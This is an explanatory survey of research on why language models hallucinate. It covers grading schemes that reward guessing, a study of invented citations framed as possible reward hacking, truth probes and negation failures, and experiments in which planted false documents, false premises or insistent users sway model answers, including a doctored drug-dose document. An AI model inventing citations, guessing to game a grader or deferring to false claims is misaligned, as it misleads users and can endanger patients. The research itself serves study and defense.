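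Language models have invented many references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites earlier studies in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were made up. We need a different argument to explain why models still invent references after post-training.

### Why guessing pays

A pretrained model rarely outputs "I don't know", because writers seldom start to state a fact and then break off to say they don't know it. Post-training could teach the model to give that answer, but *Why language models hallucinate* argues that developers have little reason to do this as long as they compare models on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

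Suppose a model has an answer that is 60% likely to be right. On such a test, giving the answer earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Even a 1% chance of being right would make guessing worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess earns

0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and abstaining is better. In general, if developers want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75, this gives 3. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but that doesn't match its own formula.)

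| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up information.

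"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to existing benchmarks, because a separate test for hallucination would have little influence if all the prominent tests still rewarded guessing. It also proposes stating the penalty in each question. A model could then adjust how cautious it is, and testers could check whether it answers less often as the penalty rises.

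### Testing the incentive explanation

The arithmetic shows that guessing improves test scores, but not that the scores made models guess. Naboulsi tried to test whether they did by asking for citations from open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, saved at several stages of training. The 900 questions covered law, science and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for works that don't exist.

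Models invented citations at a rate of 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. The low rate before post-training is consistent with the theory of pretraining errors, since a model that rarely gives citations has few chances to invent one. When asked for citations, the post-trained models invented many more, while the three original base models invented fewer. Asking instead for a longer answer, about as long as the answers to the citation request, had a weaker effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

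Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, made before collecting the data, post-training did not increase invention most where inventing a citation was most tempting. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on the surface features of citations, with no information about which ones were real. The model scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. An evaluator who counts citations without checking them would therefore reward invented ones too.

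Naboulsi concludes that rewards may cause the problem, but that the study doesn't prove it. Post-trained models might just be better at following the instruction to cite something. Settling this would require changing the reward during training. The exact rates are also uncertain, because only one person checked the automated judge's labels and the judge sometimes failed to confirm real works, which made some rates too high.

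### Is invention inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that language models will always hallucinate. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a diagonalization argument. It lists all the models in some set and all possible inputs, then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second model is wrong on the second, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong at least once, and an extension of the argument makes each of them wrong infinitely often.

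This proof allows exactly one correct output for each input and counts every other output, including "I don't know", as a hallucination. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) similarly treats a refusal as a failure in one example that asks a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer. That seems right, at least if hallucination means stating a falsehood as fact.

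A model can make infinitely many errors and still almost never be wrong in practice. For example, it could fail on exactly one question of every possible length, and hardly anyone would ever ask one of those questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki et al., 2025) makes this point and proves that good enough data and algorithms can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as desired. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, though, the data would have to contain nearly every one that anyone asks about.

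Giving up calibration is another way to avoid the hallucinations that Kalai and Vempala's theorem predicts. *Why language models hallucinate* describes a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise answers "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly. The paper therefore calls hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training.

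A system that always abstains makes no mistakes, but it also gives no answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines the limits on what a system can answer correctly when it may abstain from yes-or-no questions. In mathematical theories rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on everything else. Such a program does exist for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Imamura stresses that these are worst-case results and don't predict how often real chatbots make things up.

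Other theorems concern programs that see examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas show in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that for many collections of languages, a program that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid strings or miss part of the language. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), the lowest achievable hallucination rate depends on the collection, and for any rate above zero and up to 100%, some collection allows that rate but nothing lower.

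Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the most direct attack on the 2025 paper in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that false statements come from the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and that better incentives can't remove them. In their view, a transformer has to continue the text and can't detect when it lacks the relevant facts. They propose a Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

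Ackermann and Emanuilov correctly claim that a transformer must produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know". They reply that such an answer would be "just another token sequence" that the model learned to produce in certain contexts. Their reply doesn't settle whether training can make the answer appear in the right contexts, which depends partly on whether the network has some internal sign of what it knows. Their experiments show that an external check can work where a suitable database exists, but they don't rule out other methods.

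They also wrongly describe the 2025 paper as blaming incentives for hallucination in general. It attributes the original errors to the statistics of pretraining and uses incentives to explain why those errors persist. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two positions, arguing that some hallucination is unavoidable and that grading increases it.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

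*Why language models hallucinate* summarizes a 2024 finding by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks can at first reduce hallucination but later increases it. One plausible explanation is that when the model trains on a question whose answer it doesn't know, the loss still rewards a specific answer, so the model may also learn to give specific answers to other questions it can't answer.

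Sutradhar and Roger found a related problem in newer experiments. Training on documents about a single false fact made their models more likely to accept invented things as real. The documents were both false and unfamiliar, so the experiments can't show which mattered. They also measured whether models accepted names that someone else had made up, not whether the models made up more names themselves.

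### Accuracy, errors and abstentions

Scores for factual knowledge are easy to misread because a model can miss a question either by answering wrongly or by not answering. The main benchmarks for answering without search also select their questions in different ways.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions. The team removed duplicates and incorrect answers, balanced the topics, and resolved conflicts between sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of 2,104 questions that reflect what users want to know. The answers are all in Wikipedia, and the developers selected questions that were hard for a group of open models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, draws on authoritative sources in various industries and academic fields.

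Because their designers chose hard questions, none of these tests estimates how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use.

SimpleQA Verified reports an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 55.6, when the benchmark launched in September 2025. A model could get that score with 50% right answers, 30% wrong ones and 20% abstentions, or with 55.6% right answers, 44.4% wrong ones and no abstentions. The score also rewards some guessing, since an extra guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score, or above about 28% for a model at 55.6.

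The AA-Omniscience test reports accuracy, the hallucination rate, and an index that penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model doesn't answer correctly. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57%, the highest recorded on the test up to then, and a hallucination rate of 86%.

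The 86% is a share of the 43% of questions that the model didn't get right, so about 37% of all its responses were wrong and about 6% were abstentions. When it tried to answer, it was wrong roughly 39% of the time. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these numbers may no longer describe its best system, but they show that a model can have high accuracy and still have a strong tendency to guess.

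*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models know about people, places and other entities in a knowledge graph. Its first stage checks whether a response matches the description of the right entity, and it counts abstentions separately. Two small models did equally well on this check but differed greatly in how often they guessed:

| Model | Matched the entity | Did not match | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
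| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |

A test that reported only accuracy would rank them equally. Declining too many questions can also make a model much less useful. GPT-5-Mini declined 49.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%.

### Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

Developers could use the penalties from the grading argument as rewards in training. A model that receives 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%. *Why language models hallucinate* proposes the scheme for tests and doesn't train a model with it. A model trained this way would also withhold many right answers. If it declined 100 questions on which its best guess was 60% likely to be right, users would avoid about 40 errors but lose about 60 correct answers.

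Asking for a stated level of confidence avoids some of this loss. Suppose that a model gives an answer with confidence q and receives 1 point if it is right, minus the squared difference between q and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If its real chance of being right is p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that its answer is right, p. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, claiming certainty scores 0.20 on average, while stating 60% scores 0.36. Answers that are more likely to be right still score higher, so the model gains nothing by giving a bad answer and calling it uncertain. Users see the answer with a warning and can decide whether 60% is good enough.

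Both schemes require a model to estimate p accurately, even for questions unlike those in training. Merely permitting a model to abstain may have little effect. In Naboulsi's experiments, the abstention rate stayed near zero when a line in the prompt allowed abstention. Naboulsi also describes a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues in which more elaborate instructions raised abstention from 0% to 27.3% in more capable models on difficult science problems. The studies used different models, tasks and instructions, so the contrast doesn't show that capability caused the larger increase.

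Training on human ratings can teach a model to guess even if every benchmark penalizes guessing. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues (2024) in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission that the system didn't know. If raters share that preference, a model that learns to please them will learn to guess.

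## Does a network represent the difference between true and false?

Rewarding a model for abstaining works only if the network has some internal sign of what it knows. Researchers look for such signs with probes, the simple classifiers that Slocum and colleagues also used on implanted facts.

### Building a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built truth probes for LLaMA-2, a family of open models. The method works as follows:

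1. Write many simple statements from one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations in a middle layer at the final full stop, where the network has read the whole statement.
3. Average the activations of the true statements and those of the false ones. The difference between the two averages is the truth direction, θ = μ(true) − μ(false).
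4. Score a new statement by how far its activations, x, point in this direction (θ · x).
5. Test the probe on another subject, such as the meanings of Spanish words, because a probe that only works on cities may have learned something about cities.

The researchers chose the full stop because the network seems to use the information it stores there. They asked a model whether the statement that Chicago is in Canada was true, and replaced some of its activations with those from a run where the statement named Toronto instead. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement moved the answer towards "true".

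True and false statements separated clearly, and the directions that separated them often lined up across subjects. These directions were more general in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, so a probe trained on one kind would get the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

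### The trouble with "not"

Earlier probes had a mixed record. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained them without labels by looking for a direction that puts statements with opposite truth values far apart. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labeled statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann objected that these probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark report similar problems with the unlabeled method. A probe that fails in these ways has probably learned something that only correlated with truth in its training statements.

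A network might represent how probable a text is rather than whether it is true, since true sentences are often also likely. Marks and Tegmark could separate the two because negation reverses the relationship. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

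Another candidate is association, meaning whether the city and the country belong together. A simplified example shows how it can mislead a probe. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, a strong one for association (a) and a weaker one for truth (t). True statements without "not" average (2, 1) and false ones average (−2, −1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the score 4a + 2t.

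| Statement | a | t | Probe trained without "not" (4a + 2t) | Probe trained on both kinds (2t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in China (false) | −2 | −1 | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in China (true) | −2 | 1 | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | 2 | −1 | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained without "not" gets both negated statements wrong. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels the association and leaves only truth, so Marks and Tegmark expected probes to generalize better if their training data included negated statements.

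Researchers still disagree about whether a network represents the difference between true and false. Cheang and colleagues argue in the title of a 2026 paper, listed in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness".

### Probes and answers compared

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' answers, before and after post-training. The study used six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and 748 pairs of negated statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Each model was asked whether a statement was true or false, and Laubrock measured how strongly it preferred "True" to "False".

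The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 50%. The figures are converted from the study's own measure.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | over 99.9% | 71.4% | 98.6% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | over 99.9% | 26.7% | over 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | over 99.9% | 51.7% | 99.3% |
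| Gemma 3 12B | over 99.9% | 91.8% | over 99.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

These figures measure how the models ranked the statements, not how many they classified correctly. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus output "False" for almost every statement. The Gemma results are less reliable because the base models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

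Laubrock also trained probes on statements without "not" and applied them to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, these probes ranked the true statement higher only 18% and 16% of the time. As in the simplified example, the general truth direction in both models tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. The study did not test whether the models' answers to individual statements also followed this direction.

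Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the negated statements but failed to use it. The nearly perfect probe scores don't quite establish this. Every statement in the set contained "not", so a probe trained on them could have succeeded by detecting whether the city and country belonged together and reversing the result, even if the model had not combined that fact with the negation.

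After the models were fine-tuned on example answers, the probes trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated statements correctly 69% of the time in OLMo 2 and 98% in Apertus. This looks more like a real truth direction, but the probes read the position from which the model answers, so they may partly have detected the answer it was about to give.

Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models to locate the change. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations for the words of the statement, at layer 12 of 32, transferred 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had therefore changed both how this model represented the statement and how it used that representation. In Apertus, the same step transferred at most 23%, and most of the improvement appeared in the words after the statement.

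Post-training hardly changed the answers about more varied facts, none of which contained negation. In OLMo 2, the probe ranked 94% of these pairs correctly, and the base model's answers ranked 90% correctly. The probe therefore had little unused information to recover, and it cannot recover facts that the model never learned.

Whether post-training helps may depend on its examples. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but Laubrock found none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Post-training made the models' answers to that second question worse on average, although probes could tell the texts apart. When Laubrock added about 2,000 news articles, correctly labeled as human-written or AI-written, to the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2, the model became almost perfect at judging new articles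 from the same collection. It did worse than chance on short chat messages, because the features that marked AI-written news didn't mark AI-written chats.

This experiment shows that a small amount of training data can determine how a model uses a signal, for better or worse. It doesn't show that the requests to judge statements caused the improvement with negation, because nobody tested the effect of removing them. The study also didn't test models with more than 12 billion parameters.

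### Registering "not" and ignoring it

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced how models get from reading "not" to giving an answer. They gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and the same prompt with "cannot". The models preferred the right answer in 92 to 97% of prompts without negation, but in only 45 to 58% of those with it. Yet adding the negation shifted their preference towards the right answer in 95 to 98% of pairs. The models nearly always detected the negation, but its effect was often too weak to change their answer.

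The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the process has roughly these stages:

1. In the first few layers, attention heads carry "not" to the phrase that it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect it there almost perfectly.
2. Around layer 14, other heads pass on a representation of the opposite. For "not gas", for example, they favor the word "solid". They also weaken words related to the negated phrase, though less often.
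3. Around layer 17, further heads favor words that usually accompany the phrase, whether or not there is a "not". An animal that cannot fly then becomes a bird.

Blocking the attention heads from a chosen layer onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. This was the best result across all starting layers, so it is somewhat optimistic. In OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in pretraining and then partly recovered, which suggests that the model learned the shortcut from its training text.

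Newer commercial models have similar trouble. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a correct answer. When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but a model might still treat an odd question like this as a typing error.

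Inside four of the open models, support fell for the original answer and rose for a default answer of the same kind, such as Paris for cities. This default hardly depended on which answer the question excluded. Zhou and colleagues instead found that models build a representation of the opposite. The questions may explain the difference, because "not a gas" suggests a solid or a liquid, while "not Madrid" doesn't suggest any particular city.

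Models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. When Gemma 3 12B handled the negation correctly, the share of one head's attention that went to the words pointing to the answer fell from its normal 36% to 9%. When the model failed, the share fell only from 38% to 17%.

Yoon and colleagues then trained this model to shift its preference further when its original answer was more confident. It changed its answer in 97% of cases on the question set used for training, up from 58%, and in 85% of cases on five other sets, up from 47%.

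### Familiar names

Networks also have signals for whether they recognize a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found directions in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. Strengthening the signal for known names made the chat version invent details about unknown ones, while strengthening the signal for unknown names made it decline questions about known ones. The researchers found these directions using tools trained on the base model, so post-training had apparently given an existing signal a new use.

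Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model tends to say it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features that suppress this tendency, so the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger this suppression, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model made up an answer about Batkin.

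The circuit can also misfire without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one he hadn't written. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model apparently couldn't recall which papers were his.

### Confidence before and after post-training

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, they are another internal signal. In the GPT-4 measurements mentioned earlier from OpenAI's 2023 technical report, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from less than one percentage point to about seven during post-training. Companies rarely release the base versions of their largest models, so outsiders usually can't repeat this comparison.

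Laubrock provides newer evidence on smaller models, although from a test of how they use a stated frequency, not of calibration itself. The prompt said that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study. Someone who takes this at face value should raise the log-odds of "AI" between the two versions by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats

For a text with no other clues, the information justifies moving the probability from 20% to 80%. The base models moved by 0.18 to 1.40 nats, which is too little. After post-training, five of the six moved by 3.67 to 10.93 nats. The largest shift, if centered on 50%, takes the probability from 0.4% to 99.6%, which is far too much. The shift also depended on the wording. In Gemma 3 4B, stating the human share first roughly halved the shift.

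The post-trained models also generally gave more extreme probabilities, although they often judged authorship no better than chance. Their confidence on this task would have been a poor guide to whether they were right.

### Where a truth signal could come from

In the artificial texts of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, as described earlier, a model predicts better if it detects whether a text is truthful. If a share ρ of the texts is true and there are many possible wrong answers, detecting this lowers the loss on the next fact by

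H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 nats when half the texts are true and 0.06 when 99% are.

The simplest network in the study first memorizes which attribute goes with each subject. Later in training, it starts to compare the memorized attribute with the one in the text. Matching attributes largely cancel, leaving smaller activations. A standard step then rescales the activations to a fixed size, which amplifies what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. The truth direction appears after the memorized facts because it depends on them.

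It is less certain that real text provides the same incentive. The researchers found that events labeled false appeared together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a correct report that no attack took place would also be labeled false.

In the artificial texts, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows the subject. A network could therefore get a truth direction by aggregating its training text, and a myth that dominated the text would be represented as true. Critics who say that models only aggregate may well be right about where the signal comes from. But some models track more than how likely each sentence is, since they rank negated statements almost perfectly and likelihood gets those statements backwards.

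## Can a misleading input override what a network has learned?

A misleading input may cause a network to give a wrong answer even when it represents the right one internally. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change that people hardly notice. With language models, the misleading input is usually ordinary text, such as a false statement in the prompt.

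### Changes that people hardly notice

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for tiny changes to a picture that would most increase a network's prediction error. The changed pictures looked almost the same to a person, but the network misclassified them. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different pictures, misclassify the picture, so the weakness was not unique to the first network.

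Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Early explanations blamed overfitting and the networks' nonlinearity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is that networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Suppose that the score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small color picture, and that every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker moves each number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

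3,072 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 3.07

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.06.

This shows how tiny changes can add up, but not why a network would rely on such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it relies on them because they do predict the label. The paper calls a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change an attacker could make. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful pattern, whether or not it is robust.

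They tested this as follows:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another category, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained classifier answers "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the changed picture "cat".
4. Train a new network only on pictures made this way, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new category at random. In the other, it depended on the original category, so every dog might be labeled "cat".

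| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, random category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed, fixed category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, all the labels in the last two rows look wrong. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on truly random labels, it did no better than guessing on new pictures. The networks here did much better because the tiny changes contained patterns that also occur in real cats. The fixed version is the stricter test because a network that had learned to call dog shapes "cat" would get the test dogs wrong. The network trained on that version still scored well above the 10% expected from guessing.

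The explanation does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that contain no such patterns and from which a network cannot learn anything general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". It also confirms that networks can learn from the seemingly mislabeled pictures.

One defense, adversarial training, trains the network on a slightly altered version of each picture, chosen to make the loss as high as possible, instead of on the original. This discourages the network from using fragile patterns, but it can also reduce accuracy, because those patterns helped the network classify pictures correctly. A person also has to decide which changes should not affect the network's answer, since the ordinary training data do not contain that information.

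### When the text contradicts the model

What a language model learned in training may disagree with the text in its context. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured which one models follow. They asked six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one in which they had altered the answer by varying amounts. For instance, a slight change to the name Bob Green would be Rob Greene, and a comical one would be Blob Lawnface.

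When GPT-4o had answered correctly without the document and the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus switched 31.3% of the time. Models followed the document less often when its answer was further from the truth or when they had been more confident in their original answer. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of the original answer, the share of cases in which models followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

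Wu and colleagues used this to build a simple correction, which keeps the model's original answer if the model was relatively more confident without the document than with it. With the correction, GPT-4o followed wrong documents about 21% of the time, down from about 61% (converted from their measures). However, it also kept its own wrong answer more often when the document was right, 17% of the time instead of 4%.

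Plausibility still matters in newer models. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge and ignore the accompanying passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. For example, a plausible contradiction might attribute the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one might attribute them to a dance party. The plausible passages came from questions with more than one acceptable answer, so some may have been true. The 33.7% therefore measures how well the model followed the instruction rather than how often it said something false.

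Models do better when they can check the supplied text. A capable model can redo a sum from the numbers in the text, but it can't work out who directed a film that way. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted arithmetic errors in worked reasoning and asked models to continue from it. Accuracy fell by 58% for the small model Ministral 3B but by only 7% for GPT-5.2.

### Telling a model to check

Asking a model to check a text before relying on it can backfire, as Lai and Huang (2026) found in *FutureBench*. They asked five models about events from before the models' training data ended, and gave them passages supporting a planted false answer. The basic prompt told the models to give the answer they believed if the passage contradicted their knowledge. A second prompt told them to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to base their answer mainly on it.

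With the second prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted 74.8% of the planted answers, up from 42.7%, and o4-mini adopted 87.0%, up from 33.9%. Most of the newly adopted answers replaced correct ones. The models also became too cautious about true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy on these fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer more often.

The checking itself was probably not the cause. On a set of later events, a prompt that told the five models to prefer the passage, without asking for a check, raised adoption to about 97% in each. Adoption was lower when the prompt also asked for a check, though the prompts differed in other wording too, so the comparison isn't exact. But a false passage can be relevant, detailed and consistent, and a model that checks only for those qualities will accept it.

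A third prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the models to trust their own knowledge over it. This restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the verification prompt. Accuracy with true passages differed by less than one percentage point from accuracy under the basic prompt. Gemini wrote the passages and graded the answers, and no person checked its labels.

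Researchers have also tried adjusting the network's attention heads, some of which mostly carry recalled facts while others mostly carry information from the context. But *Memory vs. Context* (2026) reports that heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two sources changes slightly, so adjusting one head may not reliably make a model favor either source.

### False premises

A question can mislead a model by presupposing something false. "Why did Einstein refuse the Nobel Prize?" presupposes that he refused it, although he accepted. The model should correct the premise, but in ordinary text most questions have true premises, and the text that follows usually answers them.

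*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models on progressively harder questions. The hardest level included questions with impossible premises, and all four models failed almost completely on these. On the whole level, which also contained other kinds of questions, o4-mini scored 65%, down from 98% on the unchanged questions, and the other three scored between 41% and 46%. All four are older or smaller models, so the leading systems of 2026 may do better.

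Familiar names may contribute to the problem. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar names suppressed the model's tendency to decline to answer, and Einstein's name in a false premise could have the same effect.

Training may help a model resist misleading input, since Alpaca became more truthful on TruthfulQA's misleading questions after training in Joshi and colleagues' experiment. But a model that only learns to say "no" more often would not do better on questions whose premises are true.

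### Users who insist

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. Sun and colleagues cite earlier studies that found models agreed with whatever position the user stated, and that larger size and instruction tuning made this worse. To avoid mistaking agreement for knowledge, Sun and colleagues counted a model as holding a view only if it gave the same answer to several wordings of a question and rejected the alternative.

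Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested how easily newer models change a factual answer. Each prompt paired one of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, with a contradicting sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (it was Gus Trikonis). In one test, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, the model had already answered when the user wrote that a new source disagreed. A third test, on 100 of the questions, told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often models gave the contradicting answer.

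| Model | Sentence alone | After answering first | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

Models gave way to misleading input less often on well-known subjects. When Claude had answered first, it gave way on 95.3% of the questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed.

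The models could answer only 40 to 62% of the questions unaided, so these rates do not measure only lost knowledge. But Jeripity Venkata reported the correctly answered questions separately in another version, which reminded the model of its earlier answer within a single message. GPT-5.5 still switched on 98.2% of those questions and Claude on 93.2%.

The last column of the table suggests that the false sentence had not really overridden what the models had learned. When told to rely on their own knowledge, Claude and GPT-5.5 rarely repeated the false sentence, even though it was still in the prompt. Without that instruction, they may have treated a sentence followed by a question as a reading exercise, in which David Nutter is the expected answer. The tests did not include a user who keeps repeating a claim or gets annoyed, so they only partly measure sycophancy in real conversations.

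Whether a model agrees with a claim may also depend on how the user expresses it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's agreement depended on how strongly the text asserted the claim and how prominent the subject was in the training data.

### Misleading medical questions

Medical prompts pose a harder problem because the model has to rely on the user for the patient's history. Training may have taught it that a drug doesn't exist, but not whether this patient had a fever last week. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) describes a test that exploits this reliance by adding details to a patient's history that suggest a wrong diagnosis. The test also includes the same questions without added text and with authoritative text, to distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to resist bad information.

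Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. It first answered 20 mg, then corrected this to 30 mg when given a reference document with that figure. When the researchers changed the figure in the document to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. What the model had learned about plausible doses led it to reject the absurd figure but not the one that was 50% too high.

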